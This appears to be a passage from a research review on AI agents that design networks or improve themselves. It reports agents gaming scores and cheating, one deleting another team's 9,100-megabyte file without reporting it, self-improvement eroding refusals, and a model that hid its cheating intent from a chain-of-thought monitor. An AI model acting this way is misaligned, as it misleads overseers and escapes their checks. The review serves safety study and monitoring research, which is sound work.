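Jeong and colleagues took the first network that the language model proposed for each of six tasks and let the model change only its training settings for 160 trials. On CIFARTile, an image task, this lowered the test error from 69.6% to 57.2%. When the model could also change the architecture, the error fell to 11.2%. Changing both gave better results than changing the training settings alone on five of the six tasks.

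In the ten-week case study, the agent's proposals depended heavily on what people allowed. Safdar and Saadeldin asked it to improve a vision transformer that uses attention only between channels, the features that a network computes at each position in an image. In the first phase, only 2 of 42 proposals (5%) changed the code. The researchers then gave the agent access to research papers, permitted code changes and required it to support its ideas with literature. After that, 16 of 21 proposals (76%) changed the code. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, the study can't show which mattered most.

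### How the case-study agent searched

The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 96.59%. Its first proposal added a feedforward layer, which standard transformers already have, and produced 80% of that gain. Later in the first phase, only 6 of 29 consecutive proposals helped, by an average of 0.17 points. Each proposal got a single training run, so some of these small gains may be luck.

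After each experiment, the agent kept the change if accuracy rose and otherwise undid it. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this rule forces a greedy search, in which the agent can't keep two promising designs or combine two changes that help only together. They also found that the agent was more cautious than the rule required. After a bold idea failed, it made only small changes for several turns. Late in the study, it wrote in its notes to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation on the same layer.

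The researchers suggested ensembles and repeated runs with different random seeds in their instructions, but the agent never proposed either on its own. Ensembles can improve calibration, and repeated runs would have shown which gains were real.

Some settings the agent changed directly affect a network's confidence. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network to give slightly less than 100% probability to the right class. The agent rejected it on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy by 0.13 points, and adopted it on CIFAR-100, where it raised accuracy by 0.30 points. The agent based both decisions on accuracy alone, though either could have changed calibration much more than accuracy.

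### Overfitting to the validation score

An agent that keeps the best of many designs will partly select for luck on the validation data. AgentNAS gives the clearest example. On Language, one of its classification tasks, the evolutionary search lowered the median validation error from 7.47% to 6.92% over ten repeats, but the median test error rose from 1.16% to 1.83%. On NinaPro, a gesture-recognition task, validation error also fell slightly while test error rose. Neither increase in test error was statistically significant, and on three of the other four tasks the search clearly improved test results.

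In the dashcam study, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.71. If the two scores have independent noise of the same size, that correlation equals the real share of the winning model's apparent lead, so roughly 29% was luck.

Software errors were a bigger problem. Because of one bug, the program evaluated 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. Other bugs made it ignore the agents' choices of loss function and of method for combining features over time, so the agents kept adjusting settings that had no effect until people found the bugs. Li's figures are also hard to reconcile, since the paper gives 0.9245 as the best average precision of the whole study but, in another analysis, reports 0.985 after only 50 experiments.

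AutoResearch-RL ran 2,147 experiments in a week against one validation set, and its reported results come from that same set. Yu and colleagues were more careful and chose three networks from each run before looking at the test data. However, their comparison of search strategies reports whichever of the three scored best on the test data.

### What carries over from older searches

Agent-run searches still select designs using short training runs and small networks. Among ASI-ARCH's 105 designs, the one with the highest benchmark average at 20 million parameters was in the lower half at 340 million, and the best at 340 million had been below average at 20 million. All 105 had already passed a filter, so their scores were close together, and even a useful proxy score would rank them poorly.

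AutoResearch-RL evaluates networks even earlier, by forecasting the final score from the loss so far. It stopped 54% of runs after an average of 38% of their five-minute limit. Stopping runs early would favour networks that are easier to attack if the fast-learner explanation is right, but the evidence for it was already mixed for older searches.

The test for selection against a property is harder to apply to agents, because there is no obvious way to pick a random design from all possible programs. One substitute is to let the language model propose designs without seeing any scores. Yu and colleagues did something similar, and the resulting networks averaged 96.71% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.25% for EvoTreeNAD. Attacking both sets of networks would show whether the search had reduced robustness, and measuring their ECE would show whether it had worsened calibration. In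 AgentNAS, the slots define a fixed space, so a program can draw random designs from it.

Agents that can edit the training program could also affect robustness and calibration more than older searches did. Adversarial training matters far more for robust accuracy than the choice between good architectures, but an agent that scores models only on clean accuracy would have little reason to add it, and might remove it if people had already included it.

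Although ASI-ARCH's search space is open, its designs use many familiar ideas. A language model traced 51.7% of the ideas to research papers and 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments, and classified only 10.1% as new. Among the 105 best designs, the share of new ideas was 6.6%. These designs mostly use gates and convolutions, which researchers know well, but combine them in several parallel paths. Explaining a prediction would require working out what each path contributed, though the gate values could help.

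In AgentNAS, a language model designed a network to predict the winner of a chess game, with a separate branch for each type of piece and a gate on each branch. The gates could have shown how much the network relied on knights or pawns in a given position. An evolutionary search that scored only validation performance then replaced them with a single gate where the branches merge.

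## Safety tests before and after agents improve themselves

The agents in the last section designed separate networks. An agent can also improve itself by training its own weights, saving notes to memory, writing tools for later use, or changing its workflow, the series of steps in which it calls a language model. The score is still task success. Several teams have measured how safely such agents behave before and after these changes, usually by sending them harmful requests and counting how many they refuse or carry out.

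Safety in this sense is separate from robustness, calibration and analyzability, but like them, the score doesn't measure it. Comparing safety before and after self-improvement is more direct than most comparisons in earlier sections because it follows one agent over time. However, the starting agent is not chosen at random. A decline shows that the improvement process made the agent less safe, but not that favouring high scores was the reason, since other changes might have had the same effect.

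### Training on self-made tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested all four kinds of self-improvement in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. To update the weights, they used Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them, and learns from whether its answers are right. The table shows four models' results on HarmBench (400 harmful requests) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code) before and after this training.

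| Starting model | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Safe answers, HarmBench (%) | Refusals, RedCode-Gen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 64.8 → 74.4 | 64.0 → 59.5 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 66.2 → 76.2 | 64.8 → 57.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 54.0 → 72.6 | 70.5 → 63.5 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, coding | 54.8 → 78.6 | 66.5 → 60.8 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

The invented problems contained nothing harmful. To test whether reinforcement learning had caused the drop in safety, the researchers collected the correct solutions and trained the 7B coding model to imitate them instead. Its share of safe answers fell even further, to 52.25%. Training on harmless tasks was therefore enough to weaken safety, with or without reinforcement learning.

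SEAgent operates a computer and trains on increasingly difficult tasks. After training, its success rate in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, and its rate of unsafe outcomes on a safety benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Part of the increase in unsafe outcomes comes from greater skill. In one test, the browser showed a phishing site. The original agent clicked the text box and got stuck, so it never reached the dangerous button. The trained agent finished the task and clicked the button. In other tests, the original agent refused a harmful instruction and the trained one followed it. Only cases like these show that the agent has become more willing to do harm.

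### Memories of harmless work

An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 real software problems three times, saving the strategies it learned. Its success rate on these problems rose from 46% to 60%. Its refusal rate for malicious requests in RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

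After the three rounds, the prompt also told the agent to use its memories to help complete the task, which may explain part of the fall in refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. In a follow-up with five of the models, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks without memories, 51% with them, and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories therefore mattered much more than the length of the prompt.

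Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which a safe response became unsafe. Most often, the agent followed steps from its memories in a setting where it should have stopped. In household tasks, though, 18% to 39% of the changes happened because the memories helped the agent format its commands correctly. As with SEAgent, those agents had been safe before only because they failed to carry out the task.

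*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) included something closer to a random pick. The study tested five models on three benchmarks and gave them skills, which are reusable written instructions for harmless tasks. The table shows how often the agents took an unsafe action after a harmful request, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

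| Text added to the prompt | Requests with an unsafe action (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1 |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 39.1 |
| Randomly chosen skills | 43.4 |
| Skills relevant to the request | 53.4 |

Random skills made no difference on average, while relevant ones raised the rate by ten points. Another experiment selected skills by score rather than relevance. A language model revised the skills over 100 steps, and a program selected revisions by how well they worked on harmless tasks. Success on such tasks rose by an average of 9.6 points, and unsafe actions rose by 4.9 points. All ten sets of skills ended up less safe than they began. These results are consistent with selection against safety, but confirming it would require a comparison with revisions kept at random.

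### Memories of what earned a high rating

An agent's memory can also record which actions users rated highly. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases with such records and found that seven leading models made inappropriate choices in 71.8% of them on average, but in none when the records were absent. In one case, a user reported being shot in the chest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested rest and steady breathing because its memory showed that advice to visit a hospital had earned low ratings.

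These records were deliberately extreme. In a customer-service case, the record listed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and 2% for explaining the policy. The test shows that a misleading record can override a model's judgement, but not how often agents would build up such a record themselves. In a simulation where the agent built its own record, its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then got a high rating for an unreasonable refund and soon began giving refunds too freely. The paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents rewrite their own code, also reports an agent gaming its own score.

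### A search over workflows

The experiment closest to architecture search uses AFlow, a program that searches for good workflows by choosing which steps to run and how to connect them. The language model's weights stay fixed. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of designs, tests each one, and uses the results to decide which branch to extend.

Shao and colleagues started AFlow from the simplest workflow, a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. They scored each workflow by its accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. After 20 rounds, they tested the most accurate workflow on RedCode-Gen.

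| Workflow | HumanEval accuracy (%) | Malicious requests refused (%) | Malicious requests carried out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 81.6 | 36.3 | 54.4 |
| Chosen by AFlow | 93.3 | 5.6 | 83.1 |

With the new workflow, the agent refused 9 of 160 malicious requests, down from 58. The workflow looks harmless, since it only writes three answers independently and picks the most consistent one by vote. This is a sensible way to improve accuracy on programming problems, because at least one of three attempts is more likely to be right than a single attempt.

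The same voting step can favour harmful answers. One request was for a program that takes orders from a criminal's server and sends spam. Two of the three answers only simulated contact with the server by printing a message, while the third connected to it and read its commands. The voting step chose the third because it followed the description most fully, which made it the best answer when judged purely as programming.

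A rough calculation suggests why refusals became so rare. Suppose that each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others. If the step followed the majority, the workflow would refuse when at least two attempts did:

$$0.363^3+3\times0.363^2\times(1-0.363)\approx 30\%$$

If it preferred any code to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did:

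$$0.363^3\approx 4.8\%$$

The measured rate of 5.6% is much closer to the second figure. But a model refuses some requests far more reliably than others, which makes three refusals in a row more common than this calculation implies, so other changes to the workflow may also have contributed.

This result comes from one search with one model, and nobody tested the workflows that AFlow tried and rejected. If those refused about 36% of malicious requests on average, the search selected against safety. If they also refused about 6%, then most workflows in this space are less safe than a single call, and favouring accuracy did not reduce safety further. Running RedCode-Gen on the rejected workflows would distinguish these explanations.

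In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues gave the same model a memory instead of a new workflow, and its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. The model had started at 36.3% in the workflow experiment, on the same requests, so a difference in the prompt or set-up may explain the ten-point gap between the starting rates. The declines in both experiments are about three times as large as that gap.

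### SEABench

Most of these studies compare average rates before and after. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to trace individual failures to particular changes an agent had made to itself. Their test agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Its weights are fixed, but it can rewrite its standing instructions, memory or tools.

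The benchmark has 48 task sequences, which cover every combination of three parts the agent can change, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. Each sequence begins with five tasks after which the agent may update itself. Five safety tests follow, with updating switched off. A paired agent that never updates itself takes the same tests.

In one sequence, the agent adopted a permanent rule to include full insurance identifiers in all administrative output. Later, the user asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner. The message included her insurance numbers, bank account number and balance. The user had asked for "full-context" details, including banking ones, so the rule was not the only cause, but the paired agent did not overshare in this way.

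Running the 48 sequences with three models gave 720 safety tests. Self-improvement raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, with gains in eight of the nine combinations of model and changeable part. The agents that updated themselves failed 316 tests (43.9%) in ways that a language-model judge traced to their updates, while the paired agents failed none.

These rates show that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how common the failures are. Das and colleagues began with 12 candidate safety tests per sequence and kept five that the paired agent passed. They then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the updated agent failed and the paired agent passed. The zero therefore largely results from how they chose the tests, and the 43.9% partly measures how well the search for failures worked.

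A fairer comparison includes every version tried. In 3,435 attempts each, the updated agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the paired agents 833 times (24%). This comparison probably still overstates the usual difference, because the rewriting was meant to make the updated agents fail.

The full set also shows how much chance could contribute. In 242 attempts (7%), only the paired agent failed. If chance also made only the updated agent fail in 7% of attempts, a search through six versions of a test would find at least one such failure about 35% of the time, even if the updates had no effect. This figure is rough because the versions of a test resemble one another, but it means the count of 316 failures depends heavily on the judge that traced them to the updates. The stronger evidence that the updates had an effect is that only the updated agent failed in 514 attempts, more than twice as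 many as those in which only the paired agent failed.

Tools had the highest failure rate, at 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, so every later use exposed them by default.

### Remedies after the damage

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of self-improvement. They took one model that had already gone through self-training and trained it on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. For the agent with a memory, they added a reminder to treat its memories as references and decide independently. For AFlow's workflow, they gave the voting step an instruction to avoid unsafe answers.

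Zhang, Shen and colleagues instead added a separate checker that looks at each action before the agent takes it and stops the run if the action seems unsafe. All results in the table are on a scale where higher is safer. The last three rows are for Qwen3-30B.

| Remedy | Measure | Before improvement (%) | After (%) | After, with remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
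| Reminder about memories | refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Reminder in the voting step | refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Action checker | no unsafe action, household tasks | 28.7 | 13.3 | 56.0 |
| Action checker | no unsafe action, online services | 77.2 | 69.3 | 93.1 |
| Action checker | no unsafe action, computer use | 46.2 | 33.8 | 80.0 |

Safety training recovered almost three quarters of the safety lost during self-training, but that loss was small. The two reminders recovered only about a quarter of much larger losses, though the reminder about memories left the agent's success on software problems unchanged.

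The action checker worked best. With it, the agent was safer than before it had any skills, and still 1.5 to 5.4 points more successful on harmless tasks. Its success was 2.7 to 7.7 points lower than when it used the skills unchecked. The checker also made the original agent safer. When both versions used the checker, the skills still added unsafe actions in 5.3% of household requests and 3.1% of computer-use requests, but none for online services.

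To test tool safety, Shao and colleagues measured whether agents notice malicious code hidden in software from the internet. Warning them to check for it raised the refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B, and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also proposed scanning each tool an agent writes and having a language model check it again before reuse, but did not test this.

Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses that came from changed instructions or memories, but only 54.8% of those from changed tools. If the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning can look harmless while the tool leaks data. Moving behaviour into tools may therefore make an agent harder to analyse as well as less safe.

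Other remedies control what goes into memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) covers personal agents that save a user's claims as guidance and later rely on them in unrelated tasks. Editing the saved note, or firmly instructing the agent not to save it, removed the extra failures that these notes caused. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful requests made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests.

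### Self-improvement that scores safety

Agents can improve themselves without becoming less safe. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method in which agents train on their own safety failures. After two rounds, models from several families complied with fewer harmful requests, and all six sizes of Qwen3 tested improved.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) required every new version to be safe. Their agents run programs that check whether an action is authorized, for example whether a user still consents to publication. A language model rewrites these programs over 12 generations so that they use fewer resources. One shortcut is to save an earlier permission and reuse it, which is unsafe if the user has since withdrawn it.

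When only programs that passed the full set of tests could run, all the final programs in the main experiment were correct on hidden tests and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, excluding testing. Results on the consent task were much worse when the first few generations faced weaker tests. The full tests began in generation 4, but when each generation edited the one before, only a third of the 72 final programs were safe.

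One reason is that the rule was to keep the current program when every candidate failed, even if the current program had failed too, so unsafe programs stayed in use. Going back to an earlier program that still passed the tests, or pausing if there was none, avoided this.

In another experiment, old scores caused a similar problem. The researchers changed the authorization rules partway through the search, which made some high-scoring programs unsafe. When the search kept using scores from before the change, 22 of 48 runs still ended with an unsafe program, although each of those runs had a correct program in its archive. Rescoring the archive under the new rules removed all 22 failures, but 3 of the 48 final programs were still unsafe on combinations of events that the tests did not cover.

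## AI-run research in the leading laboratories

The leading laboratories now use AI agents to help develop their main models, so flaws that the agents' scores don't measure could end up in systems that millions of people use. The laboratories publish more about how much of this work AI does than about the designs it chooses.

### How much research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is too high if those models overrate Claude's part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another internal test, on difficult decisions in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next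 step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

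METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

None of these figures measures a safety property of the models the research produces. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude has changed the architecture of Anthropic's models or only the code, data and training around it.

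### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, which separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each attempt can use one GPU for up to 40 hours. The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data, training language models, and making models resist adversarial prompts (inputs written to make a model misbehave). Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

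The main score is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

The multiplier compares how long the model and the expert took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached after 40, its multiplier is 2, even if it improves further in the remaining 20 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

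Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models therefore reach a given result much sooner than before, while their final results improve at a slower, steady rate.

TasteVal rewards a safety property only in tasks that require it, such as the one on adversarial prompts. In the other tasks, an agent gets no credit for a network that is robust, well calibrated or easy to analyse, unless that raises the task's score.

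| Measure | What it counts | Latest result | Safety property included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate | share of research work that Claude led | 26% | no |
| Anthropic's next-step test | agreement with researchers' judgement | 64% | no |
| METR's assessment | speed of improvement on benchmarks | about 2 times the earlier rate | no |
| TasteVal | computation needed to match the best expert | 2.3 times as efficient | in the task area on adversarial prompts |

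Jaffe and Sherburn also tested what agents do without a score by withholding the scoring function and validation data on four of the tasks and telling the models only that a hidden test existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models nearly always built their own test sets. An older model, Opus 4.5, mostly took them from its training data, and those sets often predicted the real score poorly. An agent asked to make a network "safe", without a number attached, would face the same problem and might optimize a bad measure it invented.

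The agents were also worse than the experts at recognizing when an improvement was due to luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### When the designer games its score

The problem so far has been a score that leaves something out, but an agent can also raise its score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, records how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the agent had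 to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
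| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Even the lowest rate matters in a search, because a search keeps the highest scores and cheating produces high scores. If each experiment independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of n experiments cheats is

$$1-(1-0.008)^n$$

which is 55% for 100 experiments and 99.97% for 1,000. If a cheated score usually beats the honest ones, the winner of a large search will almost certainly be a cheat unless someone catches it. The 0.8% comes from Gray Swan's scenarios, and the rate in research work could be higher or lower.

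Cheating also undermines the usual remedy of adding more measurements to an incomplete score. The most common violation in TasteVal was training on the validation data. A network that has memorized those images will classify them correctly and with high confidence, so both its accuracy and its calibration will look excellent on them. Adding expected calibration error to the objective would therefore not expose the problem.

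Audits can remove many cheats. Jaffe and Sherburn had a Claude model inspect every run, then confirmed its findings by hand. Claude flagged none of the official submissions from the current leading models, perhaps because the researchers had written the tasks and prompts to discourage cheating. Cheating was much more common in cybersecurity tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheats such as looking up published solutions. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure.

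A shared archive can spread cheating between agents. In ASI-ARCH, the system that designed linear-attention networks, each new cycle draws on a record of earlier designs and their results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) showed agents a record of their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record to copy from, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had seen no earlier work. A search that keeps failed designs as lessons for later agents should therefore delete cheats rather than label them as rejected.

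Anthropic is concerned that when AI builds AI, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood" (quoted in The Decoder).

### Reasoning in text or in hidden activations

The clearest example of architecture affecting how easily a model can be analyzed is where a language model does its reasoning. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculation steps it can do before producing the next token. On longer problems, it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reads them back. People and other models acting as monitors can read those steps too.

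*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that removes most of the text from a model's reasoning. It feeds the activations of the network's last layer back in as the next input without turning them into a word. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits of information. A list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, though a network may use only a small part of that capacity.

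They tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

| Task | Reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Average steps generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | text | 42.9 | 25.0 |
| School mathematics | hidden | 34.1 | 8.2 |
| Logic puzzles | text | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| Logic puzzles | hidden | 97.0 | 14.2 |

On the logic puzzles, hidden reasoning was both more accurate and shorter than reasoning in text, so any search on accuracy and speed would choose it. On mathematics, the choice depends on how heavily the search penalizes slowness. The MnasNet reward multiplies accuracy by latency to the power w. With the number of steps standing in for latency, text scores higher until w falls below about −0.21. Below that, the search would choose hidden reasoning for its speed, despite its lower accuracy and the loss of readability, which the reward doesn't measure.

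Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should measure how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, and consider the result when choosing training methods and architectures. They identify hidden reasoning as a particular risk, because a model that reasons this way might never have to write out its reasoning. They accept that the text is an incomplete record, but argue that a transformer needs it as working memory for hard tasks, so at least part of a complicated plan should appear in it.

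The main objection is that written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what actually determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. If the text is often misleading, a developer who gives up efficiency to keep it may get false reassurance in return. The experiment shows that a harmless-looking chain of thought does not prove good behaviour. But following a hint takes little calculation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about long plans, which Korbak and colleagues most want to catch.

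Measurements from 2026 support a limited version of their position. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a monitor reviewed agents' actions and flagged agents that were pursuing a second task alongside the assigned one. Detection depended on how strong the agent was relative to the monitor, and METR also measured the effect of letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning. The SEABench monitor, which also read the agent's reasoning, missed nearly half of the harmful responses caused by changed tools but few of the others. Asking a model afterwards is a poor substitute for monitoring, since all five models in a UK government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

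None of these studies compares the same monitor on a text-reasoning model and a hidden-reasoning model of equal ability, so they don't show how much less a monitor would catch if the reasoning were hidden. Developers still have good reason to treat hidden reasoning as a drawback. Even a monitor that misses nearly half of one kind of failure catches the rest, and without the text it would have only the model's actions and whatever people can extract from the activations.

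### Can a search score safety?

One proposed remedy is to make safety part of the objective. This worked well for some properties in earlier sections. EAGGA, for example, removed most of a model's feature interactions with only a tiny loss of AUC. A laboratory could likewise reject any design that exceeds a set calibration error or cheats in more than 1% of test runs. It would need its own cheating test, because Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private. TasteVal's task area on adversarial prompts suggests that agents can work towards a safety score when people provide one.

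The opposing position is that the properties that matter most have no reliable score. There is no agreed test for whether a model would behave well in situations nobody has thought of, or whether people really understand its reasons. Even experts disagree about how to study such questions. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, which is about halfway between guessing (50%) and full agreement, even though it had looked for cases on which people agree.

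*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team is moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. If these tools become dependable, they could weaken the case against hidden reasoning, because people could read a translation of the activations. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

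A search that rewarded a clean translation would favour designs that produce one, whether or not the underlying behaviour was good. Training has already had this effect on written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model for expressing an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Selecting among designs pushes in the same direction, though less strongly than training does.

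The two positions suit different properties. Calibration error and robust accuracy under a named attack have exact definitions, and a search can measure them on data withheld from the agent, so it is hard to justify leaving them out of the objective. Monitors of a model's reasoning or activations are more useful outside the objective, as a check on the model the search selects.

That check loses value with repetition. Suppose that 90% of candidates have a hidden fault, and that a monitor passes every sound candidate and 10% of the faulty ones. Of 100 candidates, it passes 10 sound ones and 9 faulty ones. A laboratory that submits designs until one passes then has a 47% chance (9 out of 19) of selecting a faulty one. Investigating why a design failed is safer than trying another.

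### Where small image networks are a poor guide

Most of the evidence on how searches affect properties they don't score comes from image classifiers small enough to train by the thousand. A laboratory can do very few training runs of its largest models, which limits how much selection can happen at that size. If robustness has a correlation of −0.3 with the score, picking the highest-scoring of three designs lowers expected robustness by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 for the highest-scoring of 1,000. But laboratories can try many more ideas in small experiments first, so much of the selection may happen there, based on proxy scores.

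Researchers also review the work and can reject a hidden-reasoning design despite its better score, whereas NAS-Bench-201 searches return whatever scores highest. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make major advances on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, though researchers saw early signs that this could change soon. Review becomes a weaker safeguard if agents propose changes faster than people can study them.

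Training may affect robustness and calibration more than architecture does. Adversarial training improved the robustness of image networks far more than the choice between good designs did, and post-training often damaged the calibration that language models had gained in pretraining. An agent that changes a reward or a dataset could therefore harm these properties more than one that changes the architecture. Most of the task areas that Jaffe and Sherburn name concern data and training. Architecture may matter more for hidden reasoning, because it determines whether a monitor has any text to read.

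An agent would not need much originality to propose hidden reasoning, which has been a published method since 2024. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the official submissions in TasteVal, and it found no structural component that was new to the literature. Among the more efficient runs, most submissions combined published methods.
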